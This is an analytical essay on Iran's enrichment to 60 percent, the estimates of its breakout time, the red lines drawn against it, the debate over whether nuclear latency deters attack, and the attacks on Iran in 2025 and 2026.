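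Iran used almost none of this material for civilian purposes. It had put 1.6 kg of 60 percent uranium into targets for irradiation in a reactor, and inspectors found the same 1.6 kg in the Tehran reactor in February 2023 and May 2025. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, responded to the May 2025 report by pointing to how much the IAEA inspects Iran. OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025) quotes him as saying that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections in 32 states took place in Iran.

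### The particles at 83.7 percent

In January 2023 Iran enriched some uranium to nearly weapons grade, perhaps by accident. On January 16, after inspectors had made an unannounced visit to Fordow and left, Iran connected two cascades there in a way it had not declared. Inspectors discovered the change when they returned unannounced on January 21. Swabs they took the next day contained particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7 percent.

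Iran said "unintended fluctuations" had produced the particles when it started up 60 percent production or replaced a feed cylinder. Inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60 percent product since November 2022 and found nothing above 60 percent. In March the IAEA told Iran that the information it had supplied was "not inconsistent" with this explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The agency found no sign that Iran had collected any material above 60 percent.

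Particles enriched above 20 percent had already turned up at Fordow in 2012, and in April 2021 the IAEA (2021) found a sample enriched to as much as 63 percent at Natanz. The particles found in 2023 were much closer to weapons grade, and the IAEA took more than a month to evaluate Iran's explanation.

The episode shows how good inspectors were at checking the enrichment level at declared plants. They could have detected 90 percent uranium at Fordow within weeks. But they were losing track of other parts of Iran's nuclear program and could not rule out a hidden plant. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA had removed 27 cameras and other equipment installed to monitor the deal. By 2025 it said it could never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made.

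### Breakout time, from a year to a week

The 2015 limits kept breakout time at 12 months. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal*, breakout time fell after 2019 mainly because Iran was enriching to 60 percent and had more efficient centrifuges than before the deal. The Congressional Research Service reports a series of American estimates, including those from the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency. An earlier edition of its report includes the estimate from General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The United States Institute of Peace, the conflict research organization Crisis Group, and Noronha quote three more from Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state.

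| Date | Who gave the estimate | Time to one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Negotiators of the nuclear deal | About 12 months |
| January 2022 | Blinken | Approaching "a matter of a few weeks" |
| March 2022 | A State Department official | As little as one week |
| April 2022 | Blinken | "Just a few weeks or less" |
| March 2023 | Milley | 10 to 15 days |
| July 2024 | Blinken | Probably one or two weeks |
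| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | "Probably less than one week" |

Almost all of the fall in breakout time had happened by the spring of 2022. Over the next three years, estimates fluctuated between a few days and a few weeks. Iran's stock at 60 percent more than quadrupled between February 2023 and May 2025, but the official estimate only fell from 10–15 days to less than a week. Once Iran had 42 kg at 60 percent, any further material counted toward a second or third bomb, which breakout time doesn't measure.

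A rough calculation from the IAEA's figures shows how few centrifuges Iran needed. Between February and May 2025, the two cascades at Fordow, with up to 350 centrifuges, turned about 379 kg of 20 percent uranium into 113 kg at 60 percent. This took about 560 separative work units (SWU) by the enrichment formula, or about 6 SWU a year per centrifuge. At that rate, the same cascades could have made one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from the 60 percent stock in about 11 days, if they discarded tails at 20 percent. Iran was running roughly 100 cascades at the time. Smetana cites an outside estimate of two or three days.

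The number of bombs Iran could make is a better measure of what changed after 2022. Smetana estimates that the May 2025 stock was enough for about nine bombs and would take about three weeks to enrich further at Fordow. According to a December 2024 American intelligence report, excerpted in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*, all of Iran's enriched uranium together could supply more than a dozen. The larger stock also gave Iran more material to disperse before an attack.

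These estimates cover only the uranium. In April 2022 the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, seemed to say that Iran could have a weapon within weeks, and the White House had to correct this the next day, explaining that she had meant the material for one, Israel National News reported. Estimates of how long the remaining work would take changed much less and varied widely. Milley told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need several months to build a weapon, while the Arms Control Association estimated one to two years.

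State Department officials said that by then even a return to every limit in the deal would not restore the full 12 months of breakout time, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

### What Washington, Europe and Israel would not accept

In June 2021, two months after Iran reached 60 percent, Biden promised that it would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch". That November his envoy Robert Malley said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Unlike Biden's promise, Malley's warning covered steps short of building a bomb, but it was vaguer, and it is not clear that Washington had decided which step would bring a response.

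The United States had also used up much of its economic leverage. Trump had imposed sweeping sanctions while Iran was still complying with the deal, so Biden could not threaten to impose them when Iran stopped. He could offer to lift them, as he did in the talks that stalled in August 2022, or threaten force.

The deal capped Iran's enrichment level and allowed Britain, France and Germany to restore UN sanctions if Iran exceeded it. Nearly six years after Iran passed the cap, they had still not done so. By early 2025 they were threatening to restore the sanctions unless Iran returned to compliance or signed a new agreement, and their power to do this was due to expire in October. Smetana thinks the sanctions would probably have done limited direct economic harm, but that Iran badly wanted to avoid the diplomatic isolation.

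Iran also passed Netanyahu's 2012 line, equivalent to about 162 kg of 20 percent uranium held as gas, with little notice. In February 2023 it had 435 kg of 20 percent uranium, and Israel did not attack in response. Four months later, Israeli officials publicly indicated that Iran knew enrichment to 90 percent would cross Israel's red line. Over a decade, Israel had moved its declared limit from a quantity of 20 percent uranium to the last enrichment level before a bomb, and Iran's program had advanced about as far.

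### Two arguments for a more specific line

Brewer and Miller argued in December 2021 that the United States could no longer leave its limit undefined. Every president since George W. Bush had said that all options were on the table, but none had needed to work out what would trigger military action, because Iran was many months or years from having enough material for a bomb. By late 2021, Brewer and Miller thought breakout time was probably as short as a month. Iran would then need another year or two to make a weapon that a missile could deliver, but inspectors do not track that work, so it would be much harder to detect and stop.

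They argued that a president who waits for signs of a weapon may not see them in time, so they wanted the administration to decide which advances were unacceptable and worth threatening force to prevent. This is a good argument against Biden's formula, and it has held up, since the estimates fell to about a week within months. But drawing a specific line still had a drawback. Iran was already enriching to 60 percent in 2021, so any higher line Washington drew would have implied that 60 percent was tolerable.

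Noronha took up that problem for JINSA three years later and proposed a public red line that would be "firm but not overly precise". Iran should know what was forbidden, but the wording should not give permission for everything else. In private, the government should set more exact limits, so that officials would notice when they had begun to treat as normal something they once called unacceptable. Possible triggers included:

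- enrichment to 90 percent, or too large a stock at 20 or 60 percent
- work on detonators, neutron generators or uranium metal
- fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile
- a newly discovered secret site, or the expulsion of inspectors

Noronha acknowledges the other drawbacks. A public line could annoy allies such as the United Arab Emirates, which had accepted a ban on enrichment in its own agreement with Washington. It might also oblige the United States to fight when its forces were busy elsewhere. Noronha therefore recommends announcing a line only alongside a record of military action against Iran, arms deliveries to Israel, and preferably a congressional vote authorizing force.

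JINSA favors military pressure on Iran, and the proposal depends on that position. Noronha wanted Washington to answer Iranian provocations with harsher consequences than Iran expected, and thought open conflict might already be unavoidable. A reader who thinks diplomacy is more likely to work will find the list of triggers too long, since it covers much of what Iran was already doing or might plausibly do next. The private red lines are the most useful part of the proposal and do not depend on JINSA's politics. They would help an administration that wanted to notice when it was gradually tolerating more, though a government can move a private line more easily than a public one.

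The paper also questions the value of watching enrichment. Noronha argued that by 2024 Iran's weak point was building and delivering a weapon, not producing uranium. American officials apparently held a similar view. In the summer of 2024 they reportedly warned Iran in private about computer modeling that could help it design a bomb.

### Why Iran stopped at 60 percent

Iran produced no known stock above 60 percent in the four years after April 2021, though it almost certainly could have. Particles at Fordow had reached 83.7 percent, and enriching further would have needed only a small part of its centrifuges. So Iran chose to stay at 60 percent, and that limit may have held even though all the lower ones failed.

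Fear of attack is one likely reason Iran stopped at 60 percent. Noronha distinguishes between escalating "horizontally", by accumulating more uranium at levels Iran had already reached, and "vertically", by going to 90 percent. The West would probably only complain about horizontal escalation, but going to 90 percent risked a military strike. Iran's behavior after June 2023 fits this well. It stayed at 60 percent and more than tripled its stock at that level, much as it had stayed under Netanyahu's 240 kg red line in 2013 while adding thousands of centrifuges.

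The dates are a problem for this explanation, because Iran had already been at 60 percent for two years when the report of Israel's line appeared. Israel may have warned Iran privately before then, and the general American threat was much older, but the public statement cannot account for those two years.

Smetana's explanation that Iran was bargaining accounts for both the rise to 60 percent and the decision not to go to 90. He draws on the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who argues that a state using its nuclear potential as leverage must show both that it could build a bomb soon and that it would stop in return for concessions, because otherwise nobody has a reason to offer any. Enriching to 60 percent demonstrated the ability. Going to 90 percent would have cast doubt on Iran's willingness to stop, brought back UN sanctions and damaged its standing as a member of the NPT. According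 to Smetana, Iran was ready in the 2025 talks to return to 3.67 percent and ship its highly enriched uranium abroad.

Bargaining also explains the changes in the pace of production better than fear does. Israel's red line stayed at 90 percent while production slowed in 2023, when Iran was reportedly getting sanctions waivers, and surged in the months before the October 2025 deadline.

Iran also had little to gain from enriching to 90 percent, since its 60 percent uranium needed so little further work. If Iran wanted the option of a bomb more than the bomb itself, as American intelligence still believed in 2025, then it had nearly everything it wanted at 60 percent. Threats deter more easily when a government gives up so little by complying. Iran's restraint is therefore some evidence that a line at 90 percent can hold, but weak evidence that it would have held against a government that had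 decided to build a weapon.

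## Whether nuclear latency protects a state

Iran stopped at 60 percent enrichment, a few weeks or less from having the uranium for a bomb. Some of its leaders had long expected such a position to keep the country safe. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, quotes former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbors would see that "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy".

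If Rafsanjani was right, a limit on enrichment gets harder to enforce as a program advances, because punishing each new step is more dangerous than punishing the last. If he was wrong, each step gives a rival more reason to attack. Political scientists have tried to settle the question by comparing dozens of countries, and they can now also study what happened to Iran.

### A disputed average

The idea that a state could deter attack without a finished bomb began as a plan for disarmament. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) traces it to the writer Jonathan Schell, who proposed in 1984 that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. A potential attacker would then know that its victim could rearm. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought the plan would only make states hurry to rearm first. Neither had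 much evidence, since the nuclear powers had never disarmed in this way.

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) looked instead at countries that had latency while others had bombs. In their dataset, which covers 1939 to 2012, 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons, and only 10 of those acquired them. They found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to target a latent country in a militarized dispute, meaning a confrontation in which one side threatens, displays or uses force.

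Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They treated enrichment and reprocessing plants as the mark of latency, compared a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also expected Iran's latency under the 2015 nuclear deal to do more harm than good to its economy and security. Events have matched that forecast, though Iran's program by then was far larger than the deal allowed.

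Such studies can disagree partly because countries do not acquire enrichment plants at random. A government with dangerous neighbors has more reason to want one and is also more likely to be attacked, so a simple comparison could make latency look harmful even where it helped. Fuhrmann later judged that nobody could safely infer cause and effect from the existing studies, including his own. He also complained that his paper with Tkach and the one by Mehta and Whitlark had each spent fewer than 500 words on how a state without a bomb might deter anyone. Both papers estimated latency's average effect, which can hide a benefit for some states and a danger for others.

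### Believable threats and believable promises

*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) examines the related question of when a weak state can extract concessions from a superpower by threatening to build the bomb. Some states have done so over the past seven decades, but many others have failed. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Volpe's explanation is that the tactic works best when a state can produce fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) but has not gone much further.

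A state below that range has trouble getting others to believe its threat, while a state above it has trouble getting them to believe the promise that goes with the threat. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side also believes "And if you stop I won't".

Invented figures show how the two problems combine. Suppose the other government cares only about the chance that the state gets a bomb.

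| The state's position | Chance of a bomb if its demand is refused | Chance if its demand is met | What a concession buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor only | 5 percent | 1 percent | 4 points |
| Can make fissile material | 60 percent | 15 percent | 45 points |
| Very close to a weapon | 95 percent | 75 percent | 20 points |

The threat becomes more believable all the way down the table, but its value as leverage peaks in the middle row.

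Deterring an attack is more complicated because an attack can destroy the plants. Rivals of the state in the bottom row expect it to build a bomb with a probability of 75 percent if they leave it alone. If they think bombing would make the state more determined but destroy enough equipment to lower that probability to 40 percent, the program gives them a reason to attack. If the plants are buried so well that the probability after bombing would be 95 percent, the program gives them a reason to hold back, in addition to the other harms of a war. So whether latency deters or provokes an attack can depend on how well it would survive a strike and on what rivals think the state will do if they leave it alone.

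Volpe wrote mainly about extracting concessions, and suggested only that the same tension "may still bedevil" attempts to deter attack.

### Three ways to deter without a bomb

In place of a yes or no, Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, tried to work out the conditions under which latency protects a state. He distinguishes three threats that a state without nuclear weapons can make:

- **Deterrence by proliferation.** The state threatens to build nuclear weapons if others harm it, without necessarily threatening to use them. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them.
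- **Deterrence by delayed attack.** The state could build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. American defense intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year, so China and North Korea might be wise to treat Japan as if it were already armed.
- **Deterrence by doubt.** Rivals cannot be sure that the state has no bomb already. In early 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, feared that Iraq might have one.

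Schwarzkopf's fear did not prevent the war. Iraq had started a crash program in August 1990 and hoped to have its first weapon by April 1991. The ground war began on 24 February and lasted four days.

Delay is the main weakness of all three threats, though it weakens doubt least. An attacker may not think that far ahead, may expect to win or to destroy the plants first, or may care less about a penalty that comes after the next election. Fuhrmann said in a talk on the book that latency helps against a quick invasion only if the state is days away from a bomb. Building a bomb is also expensive and brings sanctions, so rivals may think the threat is a bluff. A latent program can also attract the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered bombing another country's nuclear plants.

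Fuhrmann proposes three conditions that make success more likely. First, the state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. Having the plant greatly shortens the time needed to build a bomb, since only seven of the 18 countries that pursued centrifuges mastered them, and those seven took an average of 15 years to build a large plant. A working plant also makes rivals consider that the state might build a bomb. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built one about as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on fissile material, and only it worried other governments.

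The second condition is that the state has a great deal at stake. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japan's airspace in 2006, nobody expected Japan to respond by building nuclear weapons.

The third condition is restraint, which for Fuhrmann means having no dedicated weapons program. He counts a program as unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build a bomb, has made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and has no intention of turning back. Restraint makes a preventive attack less urgent, and deterrence by proliferation requires it, for the reason Schelling gave. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because anyone convinced that a state is restrained will also believe that it has no bomb.

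To test the theory, Fuhrmann and a group of research assistants and nuclear engineers identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One test measures how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. Fuhrmann matched similar pairs and compared how their voting changed after one rival acquired latency, a method called difference-in-differences. This addresses part of the selection problem because it compares changes over time, not just levels. When the newly latent state was restrained, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

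The book's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, also covers fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied to the United States eventually got more American troops. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. This difference supports the view that the earlier studies had averaged together two different kinds of program.

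Voting at the United Nations is very different from deciding to bomb, though. A more basic problem is that the theory depends on what rivals believe about a state's intentions, but Fuhrmann could only code what the state was actually doing. He acknowledged in the talk that governments, and officials within one government, disagree about the same program. He had planned a mostly statistical book but came to regard the numbers as secondary to the case studies.

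Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree most directly about states that are very close to a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks being closer deters better as long as the state reassures its rivals, which it can do by keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on explosives or a test site. Volpe thinks that once a state has produced fissile material, it would have to give up too much to signal restraint convincingly. In 2023 Iran was about as close to a bomb as a state without one could be.

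### Iran's threats, 2023 to 2025

Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst on Iran, tested both theories against Iran's experience in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* His study covers the period from the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 to January 2025. It draws on official statements, press reports and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials.

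Brewer classes Iran as a "hard hedger", the political scientist Vipin Narang's term for a state that has many parts of a weapons program in place but has not decided to finish it. Such a state can make weapons-grade material, has done theoretical work on a weapon and practical work on missiles to carry one, and debates the bomb in mainstream politics. Iran used this position to try to avoid censure at the IAEA, limit retaliation for attacks by the militias it backed, and keep Israel from striking Iran itself.

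For the first six months the strategy seemed to work. The United States persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA's board in November 2023 and March 2024, partly for fear that Iran would respond by expanding its program. Right after the November meeting, Iran sped up its production of 60 percent uranium. It also returned to a centrifuge configuration that made it easier to reach weapons grade and had probably contributed to the 83.7 percent particles at Fordow. Militias meanwhile attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States retaliated. Asked about building a bomb in January 2024, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, said, "I think we have achieved such deterrence."

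But American restraint had other causes. The Biden administration wanted to stop the war in Gaza from spreading and hoped for a new nuclear deal, so it needed little persuading to hold back. Brewer calls it an "easy target" for Iran's threats. The restraint also had a limit. After a militia killed three American soldiers on 28 January, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made the militias there stop their attacks. Between January and March, Iran also diluted a little of its uranium enriched to 60 percent, after Western governments privately warned it about the stock.

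Iran's threats became explicit in April. On the 1st Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, and on the 13th Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the general in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran might revise its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said that a threat to Iran's existence would leave "no choice but to change our military doctrine". Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the nuclear program, but according to Brewer they had never before threatened to build a bomb if an enemy crossed a certain line.

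These Iranian red lines had some of the weaknesses that Altman found in other governments' lines. One former official drew the line at any attack on Iranian soil. The general drew it at attacks on nuclear sites or even threats to them, and Kharrazi drew it at threats to the state's survival. On 19 April Israel destroyed air-defense equipment that guarded a nuclear site but did not hit the site itself. That crossed the former official's line and arguably the general's, but Iran did not build a bomb.

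Iranian officials may still have concluded that the threat had worked, since Israel had promised harsher action than it took. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, visited in May and found officials there pleased that others took them seriously as a nuclear and missile power.

Over the next six months, Iran lost most of its other means of deterrence. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel hit Iran's missile factories and destroyed the last of its best air-defense systems. The nuclear program was now Iran's most important deterrent and also its most exposed.

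Iran's leaders hardly repeated the threat to build a bomb in October, though that was the time to do so if they still trusted it. Between the two attacks that month, Eslami played down the chance that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying that parliament would first have to pass a law and that 90 days for negotiation would follow. Brewer infers that Tehran had come to see such threats as an invitation to attack. He allows that some of the silence could be due to Iran's new and more moderate president, Masoud Pezeshkian, who wanted negotiations, but the timing fits Brewer's reading well.

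In private Iran was moving closer to a bomb. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence picked up signs of computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a weapon. By July American agencies had stopped saying, as they had for years, that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking at ways to build a cruder bomb faster. That June, Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites.

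### What one failure can show

Brewer concludes that all three of Fuhrmann's conditions were present, the third with a caveat, and that deterrence should therefore have succeeded. It had some early effect on Washington but never stopped Israel from striking Iran's allies, and in the end failed to protect Iran itself.

By itself, one attack is weak evidence about latency's average effect. Suppose latency lowers a state's risk of attack from 10 percent a year to 7 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is about 52 percent if latency protects and about 65 percent if it does nothing. A reader who gave the protective theory a 50 percent chance should therefore lower that to about 44 percent after an attack. Fuhrmann had also predicted that the benefits of latency "may be small and inconsistently obtained", and that deterrence might fail even when a state met every condition.

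Brewer's case carries extra weight because he followed the sequence of events. A statistical model can show whether disputes became rarer or more common, but not what officials expected. Iran's threats peaked in the spring of 2024 and faded as the danger grew, while secret weapons research increased, as one would expect if its leaders had lost confidence in latency as a deterrent. The case also bears on the dispute between Fuhrmann and Volpe, since Iran was too close to a bomb for its reassurances to be very convincing. The estimates on voting are little help here because they measure what happens after a state first acquires latency, and Iran had been enriching since 2006.

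A defender of latent deterrence can reasonably argue that the third condition required Iran's enemies to believe it was restrained. Iran was restrained by Fuhrmann's definition, since American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. But Fuhrmann wrote in April 2025, two months before the attacks, that some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was determined to build a weapon, and that this neutralized deterrence by proliferation and led to calls for preventive strikes. Brewer comes close to agreeing, writing that at Iran's level of latency the remaining ambiguity could seem to decision-makers like "a distinction without a difference".

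This answer saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If a state counts as restrained only when its rivals believe it is, a defender of the theory can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the rivals did not believe it. The condition is testable only if someone records those beliefs before the outcome, as Fuhrmann did in this case. His assessment of the other two threats, delayed attack and doubt, was less accurate. He thought Iran could still use them if it convinced its enemies that its program would survive a first strike, and that this might be easier than it looked. Either Iran failed to convince them or they attacked anyway.

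Those who think latency protects a state can also point to Iran's other losses. Brewer observes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew, but in the same months it lost Hezbollah's arsenal and its own air defenses. With those intact, the same nuclear program might have looked too dangerous to attack. Brewer treats this weakness as one of the main reasons latency failed to protect Iran, so his evidence does not isolate the effect of latency. His evidence is strongest against the claim that latency can make up for lost conventional defenses.

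In October 2024 Israel reportedly considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites and did not. Fear of an Iranian bomb could explain that, but Brewer gives more weight to pressure from the Biden administration to leave the sites alone. He points out that Israel struck them eight months later, under a US president who did not object. The comparison gives his explanation some support, but the two situations differed in other ways. By June 2025 Iran's air defenses were gone and its weapons research had advanced.

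Fuhrmann (2026) revisited the argument after the attacks in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* and kept his three conditions. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from latency. He may be right, but nobody has set enrichment limits for those countries and threatened to bomb them, so their experience is a poor guide to a state that has already passed several of its rivals' red lines.

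### Two readings of the same program

Iran's leaders knew that they had not decided to build a bomb. In the earlier example's terms, they might have put the chance of an Iranian bomb at 10 percent if others left Iran alone and 60 percent if they attacked. On those figures an attack would be foolish, and more centrifuges would make it more foolish by raising the chance of a bomb after an attack. Israel could have looked at the same plants and put the chances at 70 percent without an attack and 40 percent after one. Each new cascade would then raise the chance of a bomb without an attack and strengthen the case for striking. Similarly, the secret weapons research would have helped Iran carry out its threat, but once Israel discovered it, it became a key reason for the attack.

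Iran also had trouble interpreting its enemies' actions. Its officials apparently took American restraint in late 2023 as proof that the strategy was working, but Washington was partly waiting to build up enough forces in the region to manage an escalation and, in the case of the Houthi attacks on shipping, to assemble a coalition. A state that passes a limit and meets no response cannot easily tell whether its rival is afraid, busy or preparing to act. If it assumes fear, it will probably go further.

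The enforcing side has to guess as well. Israel seems to have doubted that Iran would carry out its threat to build a bomb, and Brewer thinks excellent intelligence made Israel confident that it would detect a dash for a bomb in time. An enforcer with worse information could make a more serious mistake. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin apparently believed that Iraq was about to obtain nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes Iraq as trying very hard to build a bomb from at least 1981 until the 1991 war. The raid therefore did not end Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, though the dates do not prove that it caused this effort.

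## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Khamenei proposing nuclear talks and gave Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. He reportedly demanded that Iran halt all enrichment, dismantle its nuclear program and stop supporting its allied militias, and warned of military strikes if it refused to negotiate. Talks began in Oman on 12 April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, one day after the deadline by Trump's count.

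### The weeks before the attack

The talks stalled over enrichment. An Iranian news outlet reported that Iran had offered to temporarily lower enrichment to 3.67 percent in return for frozen funds and permission to export oil. In April, Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, mentioned the same level as a possible cap. In May, he called enrichment itself a red line and said Washington could not allow even 1 percent.

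Iran had crossed that line in 2006, so the line could not deter Iran's next step. Witkoff was asking Iran to undo 19 years of steps. Schelling would have called this compellence, which he thought requires a deadline, and Trump had set one. Iran refused to give up enrichment, but the two sides had scheduled another round of talks for 15 June.

Meanwhile the IAEA had finished a long investigation of nuclear material that Iran had never declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency's assessment of 31 May contained clear evidence of past safeguards violations but no evidence of a current illicit program. The Institute for Science and International Security was more alarmed. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) stressed that Fordow had grown out of Iran's old weapons program and could now make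 enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in days.

On 12 June the IAEA's board voted that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites "constitutes non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement", according to the resolution quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The finding was not based on Iran's enrichment level. In a reply circulated by the IAEA, Iran argued that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent and that inspectors were monitoring all of it. Iran was right about the treaty, which sets no maximum enrichment level.

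On the day of the vote, Iran also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its attack that day. Over the next 12 days Israel struck nuclear sites, military leaders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, using heavy bombs that Israel did not have.

Before the attack, Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for more than four years without moving to a new level, and it had no known stock above 60 percent. Its stock at 60 percent grew by about 32 kg between 17 May and 13 June, slightly slower than the average rate since February.

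### Why Israel attacked in June 2025

Three competing explanations for the attacks are the size of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, intelligence about weapons work, and military opportunity. One way to test them is to check when each condition first appeared.

| Condition | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Breakout time of a few weeks or less | Spring 2022 |
| One bomb's worth of uranium at 60 percent | By October 2022 |
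| Signs of research useful for a weapon | About March 2024 |
| Hezbollah badly weakened; Iran's best air defenses destroyed | Autumn 2024 |
| Production at 60 percent raised nearly sevenfold | December 2024 |
| An American president who did not object to strikes on nuclear sites | 2025 |
| End of Trump's 60 days | 11 June 2025 |
| Board's finding; new plant declared | 12 June 2025 |

Israel must already have prepared the attack when the board made its finding. An air campaign of that size takes more than a night to plan, and American embassies in the region had begun evacuating staff the day before the vote. The finding therefore came too late to cause the attack, but it gave Israel a better public case for it.

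The size of the stock is a stronger explanation, but it doesn't account for the date. On 13 June Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is between ten and eleven significant quantities before any losses in further enrichment, or about nine if the uranium were enriched in a hurry and the tails discarded at 20 percent. Israel had not attacked when the stock was enough for one, three or six bombs, and no government had named nine or ten as a limit.

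The growth rate of Iran's stock may have mattered more than its size. At the pace of May and June, Iran was adding enough material for a bomb about every five weeks, so each month of delay left more to find or bury. But if Israel and the United States mainly wanted to eliminate the stock, they did not succeed. Eight months later, the IAEA and Western governments still believed most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

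When Netanyahu announced the attack, he justified it partly by saying that Iran had taken unprecedented steps in recent months to turn its uranium into weapons. He said it could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. Israel's decision to kill nuclear scientists fits that concern, because bombing centrifuge halls does little to stop a team from designing detonators.

American intelligence agencies saw some of the same research but did not conclude that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In June Trump said that he did not care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a bomb.

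John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, reportedly thought that the missing order mattered little. He compared Iran to a football team that has advanced 99 yards, and found it absurd to say that such a team did not intend to score. Iran's effort is some evidence of its intentions, since it had no good civilian use for hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. But a football team scores as soon as it can, while Iran had stayed close to a weapon for four years, as one would expect of a state that was hedging.

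Ratcliffe's argument is stronger as a claim about warning time. A hedging state can later decide to build a weapon, and once it has the uranium, outsiders may have only days to detect that decision. Gabbard's and Ratcliffe's statements can both be true, but they lead to different policies because an official who trusts American intelligence to detect an order to build a weapon can wait for it, while one who does not will want to act earlier.

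Military opportunity best explains why Israel attacked in June 2025. In October 2024, Israel had reports of weapons research and destroyed the last of Iran's best air defenses, but it left the nuclear sites alone under pressure from Biden. By June 2025, Biden had left office, Hezbollah could no longer retaliate on its old scale, and Trump's diplomatic deadline had passed. Waiting would have given Iran time to rebuild its defenses.

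Opportunity alone cannot explain the attack, because Israel does not bomb every neighbor with weak air defenses. Iran's nuclear program gave Israel the motive, which strengthened as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew and its weapons research advanced. Iran's military losses then made an attack less risky. An observer who knew only Iran's enrichment level could not have predicted the month or even the year of the attack.

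### The war of 2026

UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, as the Europeans had threatened. By then, more than six years had passed since Iran exceeded the 2015 deal's enrichment limit of 3.67 percent, and three months since the bombing. Iran therefore suffered the heavier punishment first, and for reasons only loosely connected with that limit.

The return of sanctions also revived the Security Council's resolutions from 2006 onward, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so the legal limit was zero again. Iran told the IAEA that it considered the measure null and void.

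In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, with the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, advising them on verification. The day after a round on 26 February, Grossi reported in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that technical discussions would follow in Vienna in the week beginning 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

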